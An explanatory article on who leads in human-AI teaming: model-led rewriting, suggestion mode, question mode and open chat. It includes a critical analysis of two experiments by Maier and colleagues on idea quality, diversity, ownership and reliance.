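# Model-Led and Human-Led Interaction Modes in Human-AI Teaming

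## What it means for the model or the human to lead

Human-AI teaming is work in which people and AI systems depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The term covers both a radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic model and a novelist who trades paragraphs with a chatbot. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers by team structure and found five distinct types, which led them to question whether results about one type hold for another.

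Teams of a person and a large language model differ in who does the main work. In model-led interaction, the model produces the main content and the person reviews, edits or accepts it. In human-led interaction, the person produces the main content with the model's support. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) makes this distinction for creative tasks, but it applies to other tasks too. For example, the model leads when it writes a program that an engineer then inspects, while a pupil who solves an equation with the help of the model's hints is leading.

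Human-led interaction has two variants, whose names come from the same experiment. In suggestion mode, the model offers worked-out options and the person writes the result. In question mode, the model asks questions, along with short prompts that offer knowledge or an analogy, and the person answers them.

### Four questions inside one word

Leading an interaction can mean at least four things: starting the work, producing the content, steering the exchange from one step to the next, or making the final decision. The model often leads in some of these ways and the human in others.

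Suppose a small company makes a bicycle lamp powered by the turning wheel, and one of the founders has to name it. She has a rough idea, "WheelLight", but doesn't much like it.

In the simplest model-led arrangement, a person gives the model an idea to rewrite. For example, she types "WheelLight", the model returns "Dynaglow" with a line of advertising copy, and she keeps, changes or discards the result.

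In suggestion mode, the model responds to her rough idea with several developed proposals: "Spokefire" for a sporty brand, "Perpetua" because the lamp never needs a charger, and "Nightmile" for commuters. She then writes the name herself. She may combine two proposals, borrow an idea from one and drop the rest, or copy "Perpetua" unchanged.

In question mode, the model suggests no names. It mentions that this kind of lamp shines brighter as the rider speeds up, and asks what else behaves like that. She thinks of a comet. The model asks who will buy the lamp and what they will tell their friends about it. She decides the buyers are commuters who are proud of being quick, and writes down "Comet".

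Open chat is the ordinary chatbot window, where nobody has told the model how to divide the work, so who leads depends on what the user types. A founder who types "Give me ten names" makes the work model-led, while one who types "Here are my three names, which one is hardest to pronounce in German?" keeps control of the content. Knowing only that a founder used a chatbot is therefore little help in determining who led.

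| Way of working | Who opens? | Who produces the content? | Who steers? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (model-led) | Person | Model | Model, in a single pass | Person |
| Suggestion mode (human-led) | Person | Person, with the model's options in view | Both: the model sets out directions, the person picks | Person |
| Question mode (human-led) | Person | Person | Model | Person |
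| Open chat | Person | Depends on the request | Mostly the person | Person |

The last column is the same in every row, so a promise that "a human makes the final decision" doesn't distinguish between the four arrangements. The field's terminology can obscure this. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, sort customer-service systems by who owns each activity and what triggers the handover between human and machine. The mode they call "human-in-command" is model-led despite its name, since the AI gathers the data and formulates the solution, and a human must approve it before anything reaches the customer. In one Salesforce product they place in this class, the service representative can send the model's reply with one click or edit it first.

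Oversight is a person's ability to notice, judge and correct what the model does. It depends on how much the representative knows about the problem and how closely she reads. The right to approve doesn't guarantee either, since she can satisfy the approval rule with one click.

The first column is also the same in every row, but only because the founder happened to bring a rough idea. An interface could instead show her "Dynaglow" before she has thought of anything. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to drift towards whichever opinion came first. For example, a founder who would have charged £40 for the lamp on her own might settle on £55 if the model proposes £70 before she has decided. Models can anchor too. A model that would answer £70 to a neutral question may answer £50 once the user has mentioned £40. Whoever answers first therefore keeps an independent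 opinion but may bias the other's. Both opinions are independent only if each side commits to an answer before seeing the other's.

### A model that asks questions also steers

The most disputable entry in the table is the one where the model leads in question mode. The founder came up with "Comet" herself, so one could argue that she led throughout.

Long before language models, Whittaker and Stenton (1988) wrote rules in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* for deciding which speaker controls a conversation at a given turn. A speaker is in control when they give a command, make an assertion that doesn't answer a question, or ask a question that doesn't directly follow the other speaker's question or command. Questions that do follow one are excluded because they usually just clarify what the other speaker wanted.

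Under this exception, if the founder orders the model to name her lamp and the model asks which country she will sell it in, she keeps control because the question clarifies her order. In question mode, she has stated an idea but given no order, so the model's question about what else brightens with speed starts a new line of thought. Her reply, "a comet", is an assertion that answers that question. By these rules, the model holds control for nearly the whole exchange.

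The rules are definitions, so they can't prove that the model steers in any deeper sense. But when Whittaker and Stenton applied them to 450 turns of dialogue, they found that control stayed with one speaker over long stretches rather than passing to the other with each turn. If conversations with models follow the same pattern, a user who starts out answering questions may go on answering them for some time, even though she is free to change the subject. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied such rules to 1,862 turns and found very different patterns of control in advice-giving and task-oriented dialogues.

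Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997), in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, drew the distinction that fits question mode best. They argued that a single thread of control is too coarse, and separated task initiative, the lead in developing the partners' plan, from dialogue initiative, the lead in choosing the current topic. One partner can take over the dialogue initiative without the task initiative. This is roughly the founder's situation, since the model picks the topic and she builds the name. The fit is imperfect because producing content is different from developing a plan, and a run of questions about buyers and their friends starts to look like a plan for naming a product.

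"Human-led" therefore means that the ideas and the words come from the person, regardless of who decided where to look for them. The founder came up with the name "Comet" for the lamp herself, but she did so while thinking about speed and brightness, which the model had pointed to. Had the model asked about the lamp's silence or price, she would probably have come up with a different name. Maier and colleagues describe question mode as a "flipped" format, in which the model asks and the participant is the main contributor. A psychologist of teams might hesitate to call that arrangement human-led, since the taxonomy that Hughes and Habli apply lists choosing a direction as a function of leadership.

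Good questions from the model can lead a person to ideas she would not have reached alone, but poor ones can use up her time on a side issue or keep a whole group of users on the same few themes. She may not notice, because every answer was her own. The number of questions also matters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) warns that too many or too few are likely to make a dialogue ineffective and unnatural.

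### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Many tasks have one correct answer, so researchers can measure how well a person uses the model by counting two kinds of error. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. These counts don't work for a task like naming a lamp, which has many good answers.

Suppose a quiz has 100 questions, each with one correct answer. The model answers every question and gets 80 right. The user sees each of the model's answers and either follows it or gives her own.

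| | Model right (80) | Model wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 72, all correct | 12, all wrong |
| She rejects it | 8, all wrong | 8, of which she gets 5 right |

She rejects 8 of the model's 80 right answers, so her under-reliance is 10%. She accepts 12 of its 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 60%. When she rejects a right answer, she is always wrong, because no other answer is correct. When she rejects a wrong answer, she still has to find the right one, which she does five times out of eight. The team scores 72 + 5 = 77, three points below the model alone.

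The 60% looks like the culprit, but the arithmetic is less simple. Compared with copying the model throughout, she lost 8 points on right answers that she rejected and won back 5 on wrong answers that she repaired. In general, if the model is right with frequency $p$, the user's under-reliance is $u$, her over-reliance is $o$, and she correctly repairs a share $c$ of the wrong answers that she rejects, then

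$$\text{team accuracy} = p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o)c$$

and the team beats the model only if $(1-p)(1-o)c > pu$. In the example the left side is 0.05 and the right side 0.08. She could tip the balance by rejecting no more than 4 of the 80 right answers where she now rejects 8. Or she could become more suspicious of the wrong ones: at her present rate of repair she would have to reject at least 13 of the 20, which would bring her over-reliance down to 35%.

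The inequality gets harder to satisfy as models improve. If the model is right 95 times in 100 and she still rejects a tenth of its right answers, she loses 9.5 right answers on average and has only 5 errors to correct. Even if she corrected all 5, the team would do worse than the model alone.

A user who follows all 100 answers scores 80 and beats our quiz-taker, but has an over-reliance of 100% and provides no oversight. The higher score doesn't show that the quiz-taker should stop checking, because it gives every question the same weight. Following every answer may be sensible if the model's errors do little harm, but the score is a poor guide if one of the 20 errors is a fatal drug dose. The rate of agreement is also of limited use. Our quiz-taker follows the model on 84 questions. Someone else could also follow it on 84, made up of all 80 right answers and just 4 wrong ones, and with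 the same skill at repair she would score 90. The second person is better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, an ability that a general attitude of trust or distrust doesn't supply.

Anchoring is a pull towards the opinion that came first. It can cause over-reliance, but the two differ because over-reliance requires an error, while anchoring can pull towards the truth.

A person can over-rely on the model even in question mode. The model gives no answer to follow, but it does offer short pieces of knowledge, which can be false. If the founder's lamp has a small battery that keeps its light steady at every speed, the remark about brightness was wrong. In that case she over-relied on the model because she based "Comet" on that remark, even though she produced all of the content herself.

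### Levels of automation and mixed initiative

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and manipulators, is the source of a widely used scale of ten levels of automation. The scale runs from fully manual work to a machine that completes the task without human intervention. The levels in between differ in whether the machine suggests, recommends or decides, what it tells the human, and whether the human decides, approves or can only veto. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

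The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews research with such scales that is directly relevant to model-led work. More automation improves performance while things go well, but people come to depend on it and may do worse when it fails. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its operators are to have the critical information they need to take over. People are least aware of what is going on when a system handles a whole function, from collecting data to acting. Intermediate levels of automation help somewhat, but generally not enough to eliminate the problem. Much of this evidence comes from simulated tasks in which operators monitored automation. It suggests that people will have similar trouble when they review a model's text, but it doesn't show how much.

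The scale does not fully describe how a person and a language model work together. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports the objection that levels of automation do not address the nature of the interaction between the partners. In the lamp example, rewriting fits somewhere in the middle of the scale, since the machine proposes and the human approves, and suggestion mode fits a little lower. Question mode has no natural place on the scale, because the machine recommends and decides nothing, which puts it close to manual work, but it chooses the topic at every turn.

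Other critics call the levels unscientific, or complain that they treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. The National Academies' review reports that two human-factors researchers, Kaber and Endsley, reply that the levels define "semi-autonomous" precisely, allow systematic study of effects on workload and awareness, and can change during the work. That is a fair defence of the scale as a measure of how much the machine does, but it doesn't answer the complaint about interaction. Irons and colleagues use a framework that addresses that complaint more directly. It distinguishes collaboration, where the human and the AI go back and forth and each round builds on the last, from automation and from augmentation, where the AI supplies information or a recommendation and the human decides. Question mode is plainly collaboration in this sense, but so is a long session in which the model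 drafts the content, the person comments and the model drafts again, so the form of the exchange doesn't determine who produces the content.

Marti Hearst, introducing the essays in Allen, Horvitz and colleagues' *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Jiang and Arkin (2015) found that researchers still had not agreed on a definition. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a practical example, LookOut, a program that helped Microsoft Outlook users with their calendars. LookOut read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then either waited, asked whether she wanted help, or filled in an appointment for her to edit.

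The choice between acting and waiting follows from expected utility. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the service, acting is better than waiting once $p$ exceeds a threshold

$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{cost of acting unasked}}{\text{cost of acting unasked} + \text{benefit of acting when she wants it}}$$

where both quantities are differences from what waiting would have brought. If an unwanted appointment costs the user 0.4 on some scale of utility and a wanted one gains her 0.6, the program should act whenever $p$ is above 0.4. Make the unwanted appointment more annoying and the threshold rises.

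On this view, neither the user nor the system leads permanently. The system repeatedly decides who leads under uncertainty, and may leave the user alone with one email but draft an appointment from the next. LookOut's three options also resemble unaided work, a question and a model-led draft, though the question is the weakest match. LookOut asked because it was uncertain what the user wanted, and it needed only a "yes" or "no" to do the work, whereas in question mode the founder has to do part of the work before she can answer.

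## The car-features experiment: five ways to improve an idea

In question mode the person has to think before she gets anything usable, so the results need to justify the effort. Maier and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether they do, and presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They asked people in the United Kingdom for a creative new use of something cars already have, such as cameras, sensors, screens, lights or speakers. The use could be inside the car or have nothing to do with driving.

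The task is a variant of the Alternative Uses Test, in which people name unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. Maier and colleagues avoided the public versions of the test because a language model may have memorised good answers from its training data. Car features also make the task more realistic, since companies give their staff problems like this.

The researchers recruited 502 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded 16, most of them for failing attention checks. The remaining 486 were between 18 and 78 years old. The researchers randomly assigned them to five conditions, with just under 100 people in each. Four of the conditions used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so differences between those four come from the instructions to the model, the interface and the steps participants had to follow. The average session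 lasted about eight minutes.

### One idea in five conditions

The paper's screenshots show one idea, using a car's sensors to monitor the driver's mental health, in both suggestion mode and question mode. The same idea can also illustrate the other three conditions.

In the model-led condition, the participant typed her idea in ten words or fewer, for example "Use car sensors to monitor the driver's mental health". Maier and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to make the idea more novel, more useful and more elaborate while keeping its tone, and to return a single idea of at most 40 words with no explanations or follow-up questions. In this example, the model might return a steering wheel that detects stress from the driver's pulse and grip, dims the cabin lights and suggests a place to stop. The participant could edit this text or submit it unchanged. The ten-word limit, which applied only in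 this condition, was meant to ensure that the model did most of the creative work instead of just polishing an idea the participant had already developed.

In suggestion mode, the participant wrote a first idea of any length. The model replied with three alternatives of 40 to 60 words each, similar to her idea but more surprising, and she revised her idea in a text box underneath. The model then gave three more suggestions, intended to make the idea more useful. For the mental-health idea, it proposed a service for taxi and fleet drivers with automated reports to their employers, a portable kit for remote workers and the elderly, and a subscription dashboard that shows a company's HR team how its drivers are coping. The participant then revised her idea again. Although suggestion mode is human-led, the model's six proposals gave her 240 to 360 words of its ideas, compared with at most 40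 words in the model-led condition.

In question mode, the participant again started with her own idea. The model replied with a sentence or two about car features and asked how this could inspire a new version. In the screenshot, it said that many cars now have infrared cameras that detect temperature changes, and the participant suggested tracking the driver's temperature. The model then gave an analogy from another field, smart-home systems that reuse motion sensors to adjust the heating, and asked for another version. Next, it listed the participant's ideas word for word and asked her to choose the most unique and creative one. In the last phase, it asked focused questions about the chosen idea, such as who would use it or what problem it would solve.

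The paper is inconsistent about who writes the alternative ideas in this condition. In describing the method, Maier and colleagues write that the model generated three alternatives in the first phase. In the prompts and screenshots, the participant writes two alternatives herself, which makes three options with her first idea. The second description is probably right, because the prompts determined what the model did and only this description fits the label "human-led".

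In the open-chat condition, which the paper calls "vanilla", participants had the same chat window as in question mode, but the model had no special instructions. They could paste in the task and copy out the answer, or talk through their own ideas. In the control condition, participants wrote and refined their ideas without AI.

### Scoring the ideas

Four experts, each with at least five months' experience in the innovation department of a major car manufacturer, rated every idea from 1 to 7 for originality and for usefulness. They were told to ignore style, length and grammar, and to judge only the first idea if a participant had listed several. Maier and colleagues averaged all of an idea's ratings into one quality score. The raters agreed only moderately. The four-person average had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect, which implies about 0.27 for a single rater. Such noise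 tends to make real differences between conditions look smaller than they are.

The second measure was diversity. A company that collects ideas will usually build only the best one, and according to *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), the quality of that idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and their variance. If quality follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 100 ideas will score about $\mu + 2.5\sigma$ on average. A tool that raises the mean by 0.4 points but shrinks the standard deviation by 0.2 would therefore lower the best idea's expected score by about 0.1 points ($0.4 - 2.5 \times 0.2$), even though the typical idea has improved.

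Maier and colleagues measured variety of content, which is related to this variance but isn't the same thing (a hundred very different ideas can all be mediocre). They turned each idea into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared each idea with the average of all the others in its condition:

$$d_i = 1 - \cos\left(e_i,\ \bar{e}_{-i}\right)$$

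where $e_i$ is the embedding of idea $i$ and $\bar{e}_{-i}$ is the average embedding of the other ideas. An idea that points in exactly the same direction as the average scores 0, and more unusual ideas score higher. The mean over the whole study was 0.35.

Participants also rated their perceived ownership, or how much they felt the idea was their own work. They rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including "I feel like I am the creator of the idea" and "I am accountable for all aspects of the idea". For workload, they rated how mentally demanding the task was and how hard they had to work, each from 0 to 100.

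### Quality improved in two conditions

The table gives most differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The quality means are estimates calculated from the effect sizes, the overall mean of 2.85 and the overall standard deviation of 0.79. The open-chat entries for diversity and ownership, and the workload means for suggestion mode and open chat, were derived by subtraction from the reported comparisons. The hypotheses about diversity did not involve the group without AI.

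| Condition | Quality (1–7) | Quality, $d$ against no AI | Diversity, $d$ against model-led | Ownership, $d$ against model-led | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Suggestion mode | 2.8 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) | 58 |
| Question mode | 3.0 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 60 |
| Open chat | 2.7 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.76 | −0.03 | 50 |
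| No AI | 2.7 | 0 | – | Highest of the five | 57 |

The model-led rewrite produced the best ideas. An effect of 0.55 means that the average model-led idea beat about 71% of the ideas people wrote alone, compared with about 64% for the average question-mode idea. The gains are modest in absolute terms. On the raters' scale, 2 means "very low" and 3 means "low", so even the model-led ideas averaged close to "low".

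Maier and colleagues write in their abstract that the "reflective, human-led mode also improved idea quality" while preserving diversity and ownership. This is true of only one of the experiment's two human-led modes, question mode, which improved quality over working alone. Suggestion mode had an effect of 0.13 on quality, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37), and it didn't significantly beat the model-led condition on ownership or, in the main analysis, on diversity. Anyone who takes the abstract as support for human-led tools in general might build one that offers suggestions, which this study doesn't support.

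The evidence for question mode is only moderately strong. Its gain in quality is significant in the main analysis (p = 0.020). Maier and colleagues also ran a rank-based test, which gave a p-value of 0.013 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.090 after it. The correction covers all ten possible pairs of conditions, most of which had nothing to do with this hypothesis, so 0.090 is probably too pessimistic. Still, the result is too uncertain to rely on heavily without replication, and Maier and colleagues did repeat the comparison with a different task.

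The study also doesn't show that questions produce better ideas than suggestions. The gap between the two modes is 0.36 − 0.13 = 0.23 standard deviations, and with about 97 people per group, the margin of error is around 0.28. The model-led rewrite beat question mode by 0.19, which is also within that margin. Maier and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of about 0.5, so they could easily have missed smaller ones, including a modest benefit of suggestions.

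"Question mode" also combined questions with facts and analogies, each of which could have raised quality. In the screenshot, the model even included possible uses for the fact it supplied. It said that infrared cameras could allow "early fever detection", and the participant's next idea was to track the driver's temperature. The model had nearly given her the idea, although she wrote it herself.

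Choosing among three ideas may also have contributed to the gain. If one person's three ideas varied in quality as much as ideas from different people do, and she always picked the best, her submission would score on average 0.85 standard deviations higher than one picked at random. Real participants would gain less, because one person's ideas probably vary less and people are imperfect judges of their own work. But under the same assumption about variation, even a rather poor judge could gain 0.36 standard deviations. Nobody in the control group had to write two alternatives and pick a favourite, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's questions from the effect of having three attempts. A sixth group that followed the same steps on paper, without AI, would have helped to separate them.

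The prompts also matter for the comparison with open chat. In all three designed conditions, the model had instructions to aim for novelty and usefulness, close to the two qualities the experts scored. The model in open chat had no such goal unless the participant supplied one. Open-chat users did no better than people working alone ($d$ = 0.02), even though they had the same GPT-4.1 that produced the study's best ideas when given a good prompt. Maier and colleagues suggest that using an open chatbot well on a complex task takes some experience with prompting, and that pasting in the task isn't enough. On that reading, much of the model-led advantage over open chat comes from a well-written instruction and is weak evidence about who should lead.

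### Did the ideas become more alike?

Homogenization is the tendency of people's results to become more alike after they use the same model. The model-led ideas were the most alike. Question-mode ideas were 0.76 standard deviations more diverse, a larger gap than any of the differences in quality. Maier and colleagues had predicted that question mode would produce more diverse ideas than both model-led mode and open chat, but open-chat ideas were almost exactly as diverse as question-mode ideas, so the questions weren't necessary for a diverse set.

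Ideas from suggestion mode were clearly less diverse than those from open chat ($d$ = −0.49). They were slightly more diverse than those from the model-led condition, but this difference was significant only in the rank-based check (p = 0.024), not in the main analysis (p = 0.093). Suggestions seem to have homogenized the ideas, though probably less than the rewrites did.

Maier and colleagues also compared each participant's first idea with her refined one. They measured both against the average of the first ideas in her condition, with these results:

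| Condition | First idea | Refined idea | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Suggestion mode | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Question mode | 0.37 | 0.43 | +0.07 |

In the first column, the model-led group's ideas are much more spread out than those of the other two groups, although random assignment should have made the groups about equal and no participant had yet had help from the model. The likely cause is the ten-word limit. Longer descriptions tend to share more material, such as the car, the driver and the sensor, which makes their embeddings more similar, while a short phrase contains little besides what makes it distinctive. If so, part of the model-led drop from 0.50 to 0.41 came from expanding ten-word phrases into full sentences, and would have occurred to some extent whoever expanded them.

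This problem doesn't explain the main result, however. The model-led rewrites were limited to 40 words, and the sample ideas from question mode in the paper's appendix are mostly longer than the model-led ones. If shorter texts score as more diverse, the model-led condition had an advantage and still came last. A shared style could have lowered the model-led score, since one model wrote nearly all of those texts from one prompt and embeddings may reflect phrasing as well as meaning. But according to Maier and colleagues, earlier studies found that this kind of measure agrees well with human judgements of how different ideas are, so style is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

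The rise in question mode shows how far people's ideas moved from where the group began, because the measure compares the refined ideas with the average of the first ideas. Maier and colleagues take the rise as a sign that questions can make people's ideas more different from one another, but the measure can rise without that happening. If every participant had turned her idea into a security camera, the refined ideas might all lie far from the old average yet close together. The comparison among final ideas rules out anything so extreme, because question-mode ideas were as varied as those from open chat. This comparison supports the claim that question mode avoided the homogenization of the rewrites. Showing that questions increase diversity beyond what people would have managed alone would require a comparison with the control group.

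Across all participants, higher-quality ideas tended to be closer to the average of their condition (quality and distance from the average had a correlation of −0.26). Some of this reflects the model-led condition, where ideas were high in quality and close to the average. This may suit a single user, who gets a better idea and never sees the hundred similar ideas that other people got. The similarity is a problem for whoever collects the ideas and hopes to find one that stands out.

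### Ownership and effort

People who worked without AI felt the most ownership of their ideas. Those who used question mode felt more ownership than those who used the model-led rewrite ($d$ = 0.57) or open chat ($d$ = 0.60).

The low ownership scores in the model-led condition may not be a harm. A participant who typed ten words and submitted the model's 40 would be right to disagree that she was the main contributor to the idea. Her score may accurately reflect how the work was divided, which was partly a result of the word limit. Maier and colleagues are concerned about motivation, because people need a reason to turn an idea into a finished product and may lack one if the idea doesn't feel like theirs. That is plausible for employees in an innovation department, but it is harder to test on people who spend eight minutes on an idea for a car they will never build, and the experiment didn't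 follow what happened to any idea afterwards. Participants also didn't feel more ownership of better ideas (the correlation between ownership and quality was 0.02).

Participants in question mode reported an average workload of 60.0 out of 100, compared with 57.4 for those without AI and 40.9 in the model-led condition. The gap between the first two is smaller than its likely margin of error, so answering the model's questions was about as tiring as doing the task alone. The model's rewrite made the task much easier, so question mode seems demanding only when compared with the model-led condition. Participants in question mode also gave the chatbot somewhat higher ratings for enjoyment and usefulness than the other groups did, though Maier and colleagues report this only as a description of the averages.

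Maier and colleagues offer two psychological explanations for the overall pattern. One is social loafing, the tendency of people to put in less effort in a group than they would alone. With an AI system, this means accepting its output with little reflection. This fits the model-led condition, where people reported little effort and the coded conversations show that they mostly left the rewrite alone. But low effort isn't always a fault. The rewrites were better on average than what people produced alone, and a participant who saw this had good reason to stop.

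Loafing explains suggestion mode less well, because its users reported about as much effort as people working alone (58 against 57), yet their ideas were not measurably better. The second explanation, idea fixation, seems more useful here. Fixation means getting stuck on one idea. Maier and colleagues argue that a vague question leaves a person room to interpret it, which a fully worked-out suggestion does not. Everyone in suggestion mode had written an idea of their own before the model offered anything, but this didn't prevent the problem.

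These results have other possible explanations. Participants in suggestion mode may have put their effort into reading the six proposals, leaving less for inventing anything. They may also have lacked the technical knowledge to tell which proposals were good, a possibility Maier and colleagues raise. The study recruited from the general public, and an automotive engineer might get far more out of the same six suggestions. The experiment didn't measure fixation directly, and workload explained only about 3% of the variation in how much ownership participants felt over their ideas.

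Two sample ideas from suggestion mode show how differently people used it. One participant wrote a run-on sentence with several typing errors, proposing to turn removable seat covers into a hammock for a small child, or an emergency blanket if the fabric were waterproof. Another submitted more than 200 words of fluent product copy about fall detection for the elderly, starting with proximity sensors and ending with a "privacy-first smart wellness system for multi-generational homes". The second text reads as though the model wrote most of it, although both ideas count as human-led.

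### Reliance when nobody plants an error

Two trained raters read 20 randomly chosen conversations from each of the four AI conditions and coded, on a five-level scale, how far each participant had developed her idea beyond what the model gave her. At the lowest level, she accepted the model's input unchanged. At the second, she added details that the model had already provided. At the third, she contributed a feature, a mechanism or a target audience of her own. At the fourth, she added a new idea that built on the model's input, and at the fifth, she radically changed the idea's purpose or audience.

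| Condition | What the coded participants did |
|---|---|
| Model-led | 90% accepted the rewrite without developing it further |
| Suggestion mode | 25% added nothing, 55% added minor details that the model had already supplied |
| Question mode | 60% developed the idea substantially, 40% went further and added a new idea |

In one question-mode conversation, a participant started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. The model pointed out that such cameras can work in low light and in infrared, and from that short piece of information she worked out for herself that they could be used for detecting threats and for personal security.

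The 90% comes from 18 of 20 people, so the true share among all model-led users could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. The contrast with question mode is also partly due to the study's design. Participants in the model-led condition got a finished idea even if they did nothing, whereas those in question mode had no finished text to accept and couldn't proceed without writing an answer. The coding therefore shows that question mode made people contribute, as intended, but it doesn't show that they became more critical of what the model told them.

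On reliance, the coding shows with reasonable confidence that when the model produces complete, fluent work on a low-stakes task, most people don't change it, even though they have every opportunity to do so.

The coding can't measure over-reliance, because Maier and colleagues planted no bad advice in any condition. Each of the 18 participants who left the rewrite unedited was right to accept it if it was sound and over-relied on the model if it was flawed, but there is no record of which rewrites were flawed. The coding can't measure under-reliance either, because nobody determined whether the two people who changed the rewrite improved it or made it worse. The experiment also didn't test oversight, since it gave participants no known mistake to catch.

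The quality scores don't show whether participants noticed faults in the ideas. The experts rated originality and usefulness but did not separately rate whether an idea was feasible, legal or factually correct. One model-led sample proposes turning retired cars into covert police surveillance units with hidden cameras and audio sensors. A careful reviewer might have asked whether the police may lawfully record people like this, but the idea's score wouldn't show whether its author considered the question. A direct test would have put a known fault into some of the rewrites, such as a parking sensor that supposedly measures heart rate from across a street, and counted how many participants removed it.

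Question mode would need the same test, because its participants also received claims from the model that they could not easily check. In the infrared camera exchange shown in the screenshot, the model said that many cars have cameras able to detect temperature changes, and the participant's next idea depended on that claim. The claim is doubtful at best. Cameras that watch drivers usually work with near-infrared light, which makes a face visible in the dark but doesn't measure its temperature. Thermal cameras do, but they are uncommon inside cars. The elaboration coding wouldn't have caught the problem, because it recorded how much a person added to the model's input, not whether that input was true.

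## The product-idea experiment: a second test with a closer comparison

In the car experiment, only people in the model-led condition had to fit their first idea into ten words. They also got only one rewrite, while people in suggestion and question mode worked through several steps. Maier and colleagues addressed both differences in a second experiment with 640 participants. Everyone started from an idea of at most 15 words, and a new condition let the model lead over several steps.

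The task was to invent a physical product for university students in the United Kingdom that would cost less than £40. It is a British version of the task in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, in which 50 MBA students at an American university invented products for college students priced at $50 or less. Maier and colleagues also replaced the four car experts with 320 students, the intended buyers. Each student rated 20 ideas, so each idea got about ten ratings. The students rated each idea's originality and usefulness, as well as their intention to buy the product.

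The experiment had six conditions, the five from the car experiment plus the new one. The published effect sizes imply that about 150 people used the one-shot model-led rewrite and just under 100 were in each of the other conditions.

### Picking a text or writing one

Suppose a student starts with "A lockable box for food in a shared fridge". In the new condition, which Maier and colleagues call iterative model-led, GPT-4.1 responds with three complete product ideas, perhaps a box that photographs whoever opens it, a set of stacking boxes in each housemate's colour, and a lunchbox that locks into a rack on the fridge door. She picks the lunchbox and can edit its description. The model then offers two more ideas, and she either keeps the lunchbox or takes one of the new ones. She can edit the text again before submitting it.

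In suggestion mode, she might see the same three products, but she then has to write the next version of her own idea.

| | Suggestion mode (human-led) | Iterative model-led |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Three options of 40–60 words, "similar to" her idea | Three options of 40–60 words, "inspired by" her idea |
| Her response | Rewrites her idea | Picks an option and can edit it |
| Second stage | Three suggestions for making the idea more useful | Two further product ideas |
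| Her response | Rewrites her idea again | Keeps her first pick or takes a new one, and can edit it |

The two prompts for the first stage share most of their wording. The iterative version mainly adds that each option "must be self-contained and readable as a standalone proposition", so that the participant can submit it unchanged. The prompts for the second stage differ a little more. In suggestion mode, the model had to make her idea more useful, while in iterative mode it again had to produce something novel and surprising, and the same points about usefulness came after that instruction.

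Suggestion mode is human-led because the participant writes a text, and the iterative condition is model-led because she picks one. Participants received slightly more of the model's ideas in suggestion mode (240 to 360 words) than in the iterative condition (200 to 300 words). The distinction between writing and picking also depends on how the participant behaves. A student who copies a suggestion word for word into the text box has in effect picked it. Another who picks the lunchbox and then rewrites its whole description has done the work expected in suggestion mode.

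Yet this small difference in the interface went with large differences in the results. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations. The diversity and ownership figures for the iterative condition and open chat come from subtracting one reported comparison from another. The quality figures can't be compared directly with those from the car experiment, because this analysis used individual ratings instead of each idea's average rating.

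| Condition | Quality, against no AI | Diversity, against one-shot | Ownership, against one-shot | Intention to buy (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot model-led | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 44 |
| Iterative model-led | 0.39 | 0.25 | −0.84 | 2.50 | 46 |
| Suggestion mode | 0.04 (not significant) | 1.04 | 0.20 (not significant) | 2.20 | 52 |
| Question mode | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 2.51 | 57 |
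| Open chat | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.88 | −0.51 | 2.30 | – |
| No AI | 0 | – | – | 2.34 | – |

People who wrote their own text from the model's options produced worse ideas than people who picked one, by about 0.35 standard deviations. But their ideas were far more varied (by 0.79), and they felt much more ownership (by 1.05). Their ideas were probably worse because most of the model's options were better than what members of the public wrote from them. Choosing may also have helped people in the iterative condition, since they could compare complete products and discard the weak ones.

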